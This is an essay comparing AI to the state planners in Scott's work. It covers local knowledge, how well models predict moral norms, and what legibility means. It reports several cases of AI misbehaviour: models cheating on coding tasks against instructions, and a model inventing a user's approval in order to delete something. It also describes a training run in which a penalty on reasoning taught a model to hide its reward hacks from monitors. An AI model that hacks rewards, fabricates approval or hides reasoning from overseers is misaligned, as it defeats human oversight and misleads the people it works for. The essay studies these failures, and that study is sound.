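An AI system that could predict a revolt, as Jedlička imagines, would have to understand people very well. Writers who compare AI to Scott's planners often assume that it will lack this understanding. They argue that the planners failed because the knowledge that mattered was practical, local and unwritten. People's values are also largely unwritten and vary from place to place, so they conclude that an AI system that pursues explicit goals will miss much of what people value, however capable it is.

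This argument conflates three claims about what might go wrong. Suppose an AI system manages the irrigation canals in a valley. It may not know that families care about keeping water in the pool where they wash and talk, which is a failure of knowledge. It may know this and drain the pool anyway because its training rewarded only crop yields. That is a failure of motivation, meaning only that the knowledge has no effect on what the system does. Or it may try to keep the pool full but lack the local skill to do so, and open the wrong gate because it has never dealt with this canal's leaks.

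The remedies also differ. Asking the families would supply the missing knowledge but wouldn't correct the faulty training, and neither step would teach the system about the leaks. Evidence that AI systems understand people well counts against the first worry but has almost no bearing on the other two.

### Half-empty ships and harbor pilots

Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) gives the best-known argument that planners can't know enough. Hayek describes knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place," such as that of a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty, or an estate agent who knows which opportunities are open this week. A central planner works from statistics, which lump together things that differ in quality and location. A good decision may depend on those differences, so Hayek wants to leave it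 to the "man on the spot."

That person also needs some information about the rest of the economy, which in Hayek's account comes from prices. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price goes up. Manufacturers everywhere then use less tin, and most of them never learn why it became scarce.

One of Scott's favorite examples of local knowledge is the harbor pilot. When a large ship approaches a major port, the captain usually hands control to a local pilot, who knows the port's currents, sandbars and traffic. Much of this knowledge would be useless in another harbor, and the pilot couldn't put all of it into a manual. Scott compares such skills to riding a bicycle, which nobody can do on the first try just from reading instructions.

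The kinds of knowledge that Hayek and Scott describe are easy to confuse because both are local. Reamer (2024), in *Markets and Metis*, points out that Hayek's examples are mostly facts that are fairly easy to state. Hayek's shipper, for example, can say that there is room for forty tons on Thursday. Scott's metis is knowing how to do something in a particular place, which is much harder to pass on.

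Scott and Hayek also disagree about prices. Hayek praises prices for passing on only the most essential information, but as Reamer notes, somebody has to decide what counts as essential. A person who buys eggs from a neighbor can see how the hens live, while a supermarket shopper sees only a price and perhaps the words "free range." Scott says in his introduction that he is not arguing for Hayek's markets when he argues against planning. Some libertarian readers don't accept this. Timothy Lee, in Cato Unbound's *Of Hayek and Rubber Tomatoes* (2010), places the book squarely in Hayek's tradition, and DeLong thinks Scott is a Hayekian in denial. Farrell (2007), in *DeLong, Scott and Hayek*, replies that the book does give Scott's reasons for disagreeing with Hayek, though he wishes Scott had developed them.

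The distinction matters for AI because Hayek's argument gets weaker as technology improves. Anyone can type one of his facts into a computer, and a sensor can often report it automatically. The remaining obstacles are speed and people's willingness to share what they know. Soviet peasants knew how much grain they had, but many hid it. Faster computers help with the first obstacle, and better surveillance may help with the second.

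People can't fully put the local knowledge Scott describes into words, so they can't fully report it to central planners. But a program that learns from examples may not need them to. Scott repeats a story about a doctor who was remarkably good at spotting early syphilis but didn't know how he did it. Two colleagues watched him examine patients for several weeks before they all realized that he was responding to a slight tremor of the eyes. A program trained on films of patients and their laboratory results could in principle find the same cue without anyone naming it.

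It could do so only if the films showed the eyes clearly. In the hallway of a quarantined house, another doctor in the book tells a student never to forget the smell of diphtheria. A program could not learn to recognize that smell from any amount of film.

### From good farming to good values

Alexander objects in *Book Review* that Scott moves too quickly from farmers learning their trade to whole societies arriving at good norms. The same objection applies to the argument from ignorance, which moves from farming to human values.

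Scott says that metis applies to dealings between people, but his examples there are boxers, dancers, soccer players and diplomats, who are good at responding to what somebody else does. He also says that the test of metis is practical success, such as whether the ship arrived or the harvest was abundant. A farmer who plants too early loses the crop and learns from it, but a village that lets only sons inherit gets no comparable signal, and the sons may think the custom works well.

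Scott acknowledges this when he mentions the local tyrannies of class, gender, age and lineage in Russian villages before collectivization, and when he says that guilds and other groups often keep useful knowledge to themselves. Hayek extends the argument from skills to norms more openly than Scott does. According to Reamer, Hayek argued that inherited moral rules may contain the experience of many generations, and that people should follow them even when nobody can show what they are for.

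An AI system that perfectly predicted a village's judgments would also predict its prejudices. This weakens the advice people sometimes draw from Scott, that AI systems should defer to local norms. The advice assumes that those norms are good, and a village's skill at farming isn't evidence that they are. The argument from ignorance is unaffected, because it assumes only that values are hard to write down.

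### Learning without rules

The argument's weakest premise is that an AI system gets its values from an explicit list. Scott's own model of metis is the mother tongue, which children learn by imitation and by trial and error, through what he calls "successive, self-correcting approximations". Someone could know every rule of grammar and still be unable to speak.

Language models learn in a way that loosely resembles this. During training, a model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program adjusts it slightly to make the right answer more likely. Nobody gives it rules of grammar. Computers have therefore learned language, Scott's example of what rules can't teach, without being given the rules. This doesn't prove that they can learn seamanship, but it does show that a machine can sometimes learn a skill that nobody can write down. In *High Modernism made our world*, Farrell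 says that language models aren't techne, because a model is nothing like a rule, and that they aren't metis either. He leaves open whether machine learning can capture tacit knowledge better than the old planners' categories did.

Much informal practice does get written down, though seldom as instructions. People apply norms to particular cases when they ask advice columnists about their in-laws, argue on forums about who should pay for dinner, or write novels in which somebody says the wrong thing at a funeral. A user can also ask a model about a particular case, such as whether it would be rude to leave a funeral early to catch the last bus. Tanzanian officials had one plan for millions of people and no way to ask about individual cases like this.

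But writing covers some people's knowledge much better than others'. Shortly before Scott arrived in a Malaysian village to do fieldwork, large red ants infested a mango tree outside the house where he would live. The head of the household, an elderly man named Mat Isa, knew that small black ants were the red ants' enemies and that black ants would lay eggs inside the curled, dry leaves of the nipah palm. He left some near the black ants' colonies until the leaves were full of eggs, then moved them to the tree. After about a week of fighting, the black ants controlled the ground around the tree and the fruit was safe. A language model may well be able to describe this method today, because Scott, a Yale professor, happened to be living there and wrote it down, but most of what Mat Isa's neighbors knew went unrecorded.

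### How well models predict moral judgments

Researchers can test the claim about missing knowledge directly by comparing a model's answers with people's. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) had models predict how Americans, on average, judge everyday behavior in various settings. GPT-4.5's predictions accounted for 89 percent of the variation in the average ratings and GPT-5's for 91 percent, although GPT-4.5 had the smaller average error. The models came closer to the average ratings than nearly every person did.

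This result is impressive, especially since most of these norms are unwritten, but it concerns averages. If 70 people find a behavior harmless and 30 find it deeply offensive, a model can predict the average rating exactly without representing the minority's view. The models' remaining errors are also systematic. Individual people's mistakes about a norm partly cancel out, but a mistake in a popular model reaches everyone who uses it.

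Language models' moral judgments can also resemble people's. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 rated 464 moral scenarios and its ratings correlated with people's at 0.95. In another, participants judged GPT-4o's moral reasoning slightly better than an expert ethicist's. The paper questions whether such results mean a model can stand in for people.

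Two papers from 2026 give reasons for that doubt. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) asked five models and two groups of people (125 and 742 participants) to judge the character and motives of a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing. The doctor either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models ranked the doctor's moral character in the same order as people did, but rated whistleblowers as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile. The models' ratings changed little when the prompts reproduced the stories and the demographic profiles of the human samples. A hospital that used such a model to plan its reporting policy might correctly learn that people admire whistleblowers but underestimate how much people also distrust them.

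*Value Entanglement* (2026) tested whether models confuse different meanings of "good." Among people, ratings of how moral something was had almost no correlation with its economic value (0.05). Several models mixed the two up, with correlations between their moral and economic ratings of 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 0.46 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.73 for the small open model Qwen2.5 7B. Models also tended to rate a sentence as morally worse if its grammar was worse. If a welfare office used a model with that fault to read complaints, people who write badly would get less sympathy, and they are often the people whose local knowledge never reached an office.

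Several of these models are small or cheap, so the problem may be milder in the best ones. Still, the evidence as a whole makes it hard to argue that AI systems simply lack information about what people value. They predict the usual verdict on common cases in American life about as well as anyone, but they are less reliable about the reasons behind it.

### Where the differences between cultures go

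Models do worse on questions about how societies differ. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' answers with survey results from many countries. For 16 societies, it also prompted the models in the local language, which ought to help.

| Model, prompted in the local language | Correlation with real differences | Spread between societies (1 = no flattening) | Share of the real difference recovered |
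|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The last column comes from a regression in which 1 would mean that a model fully recovered the surveyed differences. If two societies are two points apart on a norm, GPT-5 would on average put them slightly less than one point apart.

The middle column shows that with English prompts, the spread was only about 0.40 to 0.46 for all four models. Prompting in the local language raised Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.82, so its answers varied between societies nearly as much as people's do. But the correlation stayed low, so much of the added variation didn't match the real differences between societies. GPT-5.4 was no better than the older GPT-5 on this measure, so newer models don't necessarily fix the problem.

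Results depend a lot on the model tested. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) found that one of Google's Gemma models agreed well with local moral views in many countries, while some large versions of Meta's Llama had near-zero or negative correlations with those views.

Open-ended tasks show the same flattening. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compared the morals that people and models drew from stories in different languages. Every model's morals were more alike across languages than people's were. The models favored widely shared values such as security and benevolence, and neglected rarer or more contested ones such as power and pleasure.

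Readers preferred morals written by people from their own culture to those written by people from another, but they preferred the models' morals to both. Brasília's residents disliked what the planners had left out. If readers generally prefer the models' morals, though, user ratings won't correct the flattening, and training on those ratings could make it worse.

Scott says high-modernist planners designed for "singularly abstract" people, who needed so many square feet of housing and so many liters of water but had no tastes, history or opinions. A model that gives a Malaysian farmer roughly the advice it would give a Californian makes a milder version of the same mistake. The claim about missing knowledge therefore still holds in a narrower form, because models are much less reliable about what people in a particular place value than about what people value in general. Scott was concerned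 with that local knowledge.

### High-tech modernism

Farrell has argued that the comparison with planners still applies when the categories are finer. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) define "high-tech modernism" as the use of machine learning to organize social, economic and political life. They think it comes from the same wish for control as high modernism. Bureaucrats sorted people into categories and acted on those categories, and algorithms now do both.

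They concede that machine learning discards much less information than a census form does. Netflix sorts its viewers into more than two thousand "microcommunities," and what a viewer watches can move them to a different one or perhaps even create a new one. They also grant that such systems pick up tacit information, sometimes with uncanny accuracy.

Farrell and Fourcade's main objection is that systems that learn from data can weaken feedback from the people they classify. American lenders used to refuse loans in certain neighborhoods, many of them Black, and anybody who looked at the map could see it. After the law banned this kind of discrimination, lenders turned to scores for individual borrowers. Some now use machine learning on signals as faint as the average battery level of a borrower's phone. Borrowers grouped by such a signal don't know that they are a group, so they can't find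 each other and protest as people in a redlined neighborhood could.

The opposing view is that learned categories avoid the crudeness that made high modernism dangerous. One reader made a good case for it in a comment on *High Modernism made our world*. Software start-ups often try something on a small scale, watch what users do, and expand only what works. The reader calls this a folk art of discovering metis. It follows Scott's advice to take small steps and observe the results, which the older planners rarely did.

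*Seeing Like a Data Structure* disputes this, arguing that when Spotify's AI invents clever new musical genres, the company is still trying to create legibility, only with better tools. This objection seems hasty. If the problem with the planners' categories was that they left out what mattered, then a system that leaves out less has less of that problem, and sorting viewers into two thousand kinds leaves out less than treating all citizens as one kind.

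The complaint against high-modernist planners was partly that their knowledge was crude, and partly that they set goals for other people. When a start-up keeps "what works," that usually means what keeps customers or brings in money. Farrell and Fourcade point out that social media companies choose what their algorithms maximize and mostly choose engagement, the time people spend scrolling and watching. A more detailed picture of each user then helps the company hold that user's attention. The company has most of the knowledge that the planners lacked, but it still sets the goal for its users.

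Scott calls it a serious error to think that metis disappears only as a by-product of progress. Following the economist Stephen Marglin, he argues that factory owners sometimes preferred less efficient methods because those methods gave them more control over the work. The management theorist Frederick Taylor wanted managers to gather the traditional knowledge of workmen and reduce it to rules and formulas. By training a model on its employees' work, a firm can now gather much of that knowledge without reducing it to rules and formulas.

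### Knowing without acting on it

A social media company can know that a user wants to sleep and still show another video. This is a failure of motivation, and an AI system could fail in the same way. Its training may have taught it to do something other than what people value, even if it can describe those values exactly.

The tests of moral knowledge can't rule this out, because they measure a model's answers to direct questions. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) warns that models may recognize a questionnaire about values and give polished answers that don't match how they behave in use. It therefore examines the advice that models give about careers, families and health, which is closer to action than questionnaire answers are, though still some way from it.

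Models' behavior in training and in use is stronger evidence. Models that had clear instructions not to cheat on impossible coding tasks still cheated on some of them. The model that made up a quotation of a user's approval so it could delete something is a better example, because it probably wouldn't have done so without some grasp that approval was required. These cases don't prove that the model understood the norm as a person would, but ignorance is a poor explanation for the invented approval.

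Examples of ignorant planners don't illustrate this kind of failure, and they suggest the wrong remedy. If officials moved families away from good soil because they didn't know about the soil, they should have asked the families. People who apply that lesson to AI will want broader surveys, more languages in the training data and more consultation. These would help with the flattening of cultures, but they wouldn't make a system act on what it learned, and a system with bad goals could use a better understanding of people to manipulate them. Readers should have seen this risk in the word metis. Scott takes the word from the Greeks and notes that translators usually render it as "cunning." The Greeks praised Odysseus for having plenty of metis, and he used his understanding of his enemies to outwit them.

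A model's knowledge does make its designers' job easier in one way, which partly answers Weyl's worry about values that engineers can't express in formal language. If the model already recognizes kindness, rudeness and broken promises, its designers don't have to define them. They still have to get the model to act reliably on what it recognizes, and then check whether it does. Checking is hard because a model that predicts human judgments well can also predict which answers its examiners hope to hear.

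The skill problem also remains, though it looks more ordinary. An AI system with excellent values could still run a ship onto a sandbar in an unfamiliar harbor. Captains solved this problem by handing over to a local pilot. An AI system could do the same if it could detect when it needed one and if ports still employed pilots.

Among the planning cases, the Soviet famine is the closest match for a system that knows what people need but is not motivated to provide it, because the rulers knew people were starving and wanted the grain anyway. The case has little to do with unwritten local knowledge, and anyone who uses it as a warning about AI still has to explain why training would produce a system with such priorities.

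## Two meanings of legibility

Collective farms made it easier for Moscow to see what the villages had grown, but the villagers could not see the accurate harvest figures, which Moscow kept secret. Scott calls what Moscow gained "legibility." Alignment researchers use the same word, but they want people to be able to understand AI systems, which is closer to what the villagers lacked.

### Who reads whom

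Before they answer, many language models write out their working in a text called a chain of thought. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call this text legible if a human can read and follow it. They have another model grade it from 0, for gibberish or the wrong language, to 4, for text that is easy to follow throughout. A confused or mistaken argument can still score 4. They separately measure coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Neither score measures faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects what the model actually computed.

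Emmons and colleagues tested five models on hard questions, and the models scored between 97 and almost 100 percent for legibility. The researchers warn that this may not last, because changes in training or design could move the reasoning out of readable text.

Whether legibility protects people or exposes them depends on who has power over whom.

| What someone reads | Who reads it | Who has the power |
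|---|---|---|
| A register of landholders | Tax officials | The officials reading it |
| A model's reasoning during training | The developer | The developer reading it |
| A law in plain language | Citizens | The government that wrote it |
| The reasoning of a system that decides welfare claims | Claimants, if the office lets them | The office that runs the system |

Scott's cases are weak evidence that forcing AI systems to be readable will ruin something. Planners did ruin forests and villages by forcing them into a form that outsiders could read, but the people who lost out were mostly the ones the state was trying to read. Requiring a model to reason in English doesn't harm a comparable group. The model might work less efficiently, but the developers and customers who bear that loss can notice it and decide whether readability is worth it.

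An official in the welfare office who didn't want to explain the system's decisions could misuse Scott's argument about the value of knowledge that nobody can write down, leaving claimants with a refusal they couldn't challenge. It would also be a mistake to conclude from AI research that legibility is good in general, and therefore to support letting the office read claimants' private messages.

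A system can also be legible only to its developer. Emmons and colleagues graded the models' internal reasoning rather than the summaries that companies show to users, so they could test only models whose internal reasoning they could access. A claimant usually can't access that reasoning.

The word has another, largely unrelated meaning in alignment writing, where it describes how well people can understand an argument about risk, rather than a population or a machine. In *legible vs illegible ai safety problems*, the cryptographer Wei Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough that they probably wouldn't release an AI system before someone solved it. They are likely to overlook an illegible problem.

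### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that people could lose influence as institutions stop needing them, have reasons to oppose legibility in Scott's sense and to want it in the other sense. They warn that AI could expand surveillance and make it more accurate, until a state could predict unrest and shut it down before it put pressure on the government. They also fear that AI will make laws too complicated for citizens to understand.

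Their proposals mostly point the other way, toward making institutions readable to the people who live under them. They want AI systems, or at least their outputs, to be understandable enough that people can still find their own way through law, science and official procedures. They also propose measuring how much influence people still have:

- In the economy, AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised.
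- In culture, the share of widely consumed content that people create, and how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems are.
- In politics, the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in courts, policy and security forces, and how well democratic procedures still affect outcomes.

Most of these would require companies and governments to disclose more about themselves, but the measure of relationships would require someone to find out how attached people are to their chatbots. Kulveit and colleagues also want stronger monitoring of AI systems in use and their influence on users. An anonymous survey could supply some of this information, but reading people's conversations would be more precise. A state that read them to protect human influence would have built the kind of surveillance the paper warns about.

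The measures could also become targets. Suppose a company makes 1,000 major decisions a year and AI makes 600 of them. If a regulator objects, the company can have a manager spend twenty seconds approving each of the 600. The reported share made by AI falls from 60 percent to zero, and the approvals take the manager less than three and a half hours in total. A legislature could cut a 200-page act to 40 pages by leaving the details to an agency, whose rules then run to 300 pages. Kulveit and colleagues themselves call complexity a proxy for whether people can understand the law.

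These measures are proposed for detecting a problem, and people have little reason to distort a statistic that doesn't affect them. But Kulveit and colleagues also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing revenue that AI generates, and a government would need similar figures to enforce either policy. Companies would then have the same reason to relabel AI's work as French householders had to brick up their windows. The researchers expect something like this, writing that firms may have strong incentives to hand authority to AI regardless of the letter or spirit of the law. They regard limits on AI's influence as stopgaps.

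Some measures are harder to fake than others. Instead of counting a new law's pages, a government could ask a random sample of adults to read the law and say what it requires them to do. To improve the results, drafters would have to get people to understand at least some of the law, even if they concentrated on the questions most likely to be asked.

Heitzig and Potham propose having AI systems deliberately optimize a metric of people's long-term power. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) discusses their proposal and criticizes two older ways of measuring power. One, called POWER, averages how well an agent could do across many possible goals. Someone who received large rewards whatever they did would score highly while controlling nothing. The other, called empowerment, measures how strongly an agent's actions affect the future but ignores what the agent wants.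 An AI system that maximized it could give someone a thousand switches, none connected to anything they cared about. The paper doesn't make these criticisms of Heitzig and Potham's metric, which it describes as compatible with its own analysis, but they show how much the outcome depends on the definition of power once a powerful system is optimizing for it.

### Penalizing what a model writes

Scott's warning does carry over to AI when overseers punish what they read. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report at length.

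During training, language about hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent at the end.

If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who tracked the model's language would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had increased.

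Suppose an honest attempt at a task earns an average reward of 0.4, a hack earns 0.9, and mentioning the hack in the reasoning incurs a penalty of 0.8.

| What the model does | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Hack, mentioned in the reasoning | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hack, not mentioned | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Without the penalty, a hack scores the same whether or not the model mentions it. With the penalty, the highest-scoring option is to hack without mentioning it, and the lowest is to mention the hack. Training strengthens whatever scored well, so it pushes the model toward silent hacks even if the model has no intent to deceive. The penalty would work as intended if the model couldn't hack without writing about it first, which is more likely on tasks hard enough to need written reasoning.

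Google had some evidence that the penalty was responsible. In a comparable run, after it had hidden the model's thoughts, the amount of language about hacking stayed roughly constant. But the affected run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the size of the effect could be different elsewhere. The rise in hacking itself may have had other causes, since models often learn to hack during training without such a penalty. The figures also depend on Google recognizing hacks that the model doesn't mention, and it may have missed some.

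Earlier research had given reason to expect this. In March 2025, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reported that a model reading another model's reasoning could catch far more cheating than one that saw only its actions and outputs. This worked even when the monitoring model was the weaker one. Rewarding the trained model for reasoning that passed inspection helped under light optimization, but under heavy optimization the model learned to cheat while hiding its intentions.

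The legibility scores that Emmons and colleagues propose might not reveal that a chain of thought leaves out a hack, because it can still be perfectly easy to read and score 4. Its coverage score should fall if the missing part was needed to reach the answer, but they grade only correct answers to hard problems and don't test models that are trying to evade the scoring. They also note that a model could game the coverage score on a multiple-choice question by reasoning badly and then claiming to have guessed at random, since that claim earns full marks. They recommend checking that such claims are rare.

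Like the officials Scott describes, AI developers can make their information less reliable by acting on it. Peasants hid grain because officials took what they found, so each seizure made the next count less accurate. Training can similarly teach a model to hide cheating, even if the model has no stake in what it hides. The complaint that the state harmed the people it counted is harder to apply to AI, because a developer who stops a model from cheating has done nothing wrong.

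One remedy is to keep reading the reasoning but not to base rewards on it. Dragan and Popa use the result to explain why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. American aviation has a similar arrangement for pilots. Since the 1970s, they have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly. In return, the regulator learns about dangers that pilots would otherwise have kept to themselves.

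When developers find cheating, the obvious response is to fix the faulty task. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) test a different response in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. When a monitor detects a hack, their method confines what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. This can also prevent hacks that the monitor missed. So far they have tried it only with small models and simple monitors.

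### Citizens who are hard to read

Citizens who hide things from a state may be protecting themselves from it. Alston and Carugati use "opacity" to mean how much of people's lives the state can't see in practice, regardless of their legal right to privacy. A country with weak privacy laws and widespread encryption may have as much opacity as one with strong laws and little encryption. People have sought opacity since ancient times. In Mesopotamia, the earliest evidence of resistance to written records dates from almost a thousand years after writing was invented, when people moved to remote areas to escape taxes, forced labor and conscription.

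Some opacity also lets people find out that a policy is wrong. The Xiaogang villagers who secretly went back to household farming needed a harvest before they had anything to show officials. A government able to watch every field might have stopped them in the first week. This argument applies more strongly to a state with AI surveillance, which could catch small acts of disobedience before anyone learned from them.

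Alston and Carugati think democracies tend to lose opacity even when nobody decides they should. Officials adopt a new technology first, and courts and legislatures correct them later. The corrections usually apply only to the future, so the state keeps the data it has gathered. Mistakes in favor of privacy are also easier to undo than mistakes in favor of surveillance. Suppose courts make five mistakes in each direction, and later reverse four that favored privacy but only one that favored surveillance. Four mistakes in favor of surveillance would remain, against one in favor of privacy, although the courts began with no bias.

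The opposing case is that people can't hold an institution to account without standardized records. To find out whether a welfare algorithm treats disabled claimants unfairly, an auditor needs to know which claimants are disabled, what each one asked for and what the decision was. An office that recorded none of this would protect its claimants' privacy but make any unfairness nearly impossible to prove. Markevich and colleagues used the Stalin government's own records to show how much grain it took.

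Standard records matter for AI companies too. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all report on whether their models' reasoning is readable, but define readability differently. It proposes that companies report an average score from 0 to 4, assigned by an automatic grader calibrated against human ratings. A shared scale would provide the kind of legibility that a standard bushel gave peasants, by making it harder for the stronger party to choose its own measure. Companies might then train their models to score well on the scale, so outsiders would also need to check for hidden reasoning.

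The two cases conflict most over records about individuals, such as the disabled claimants. A common compromise is to publish totals and keep individual answers confidential, as the US census does. But during the Second World War, Congress suspended that protection, and in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. Removing names from the records helps less than it once did, because software can now link separate datasets and infer much of what each leaves out.
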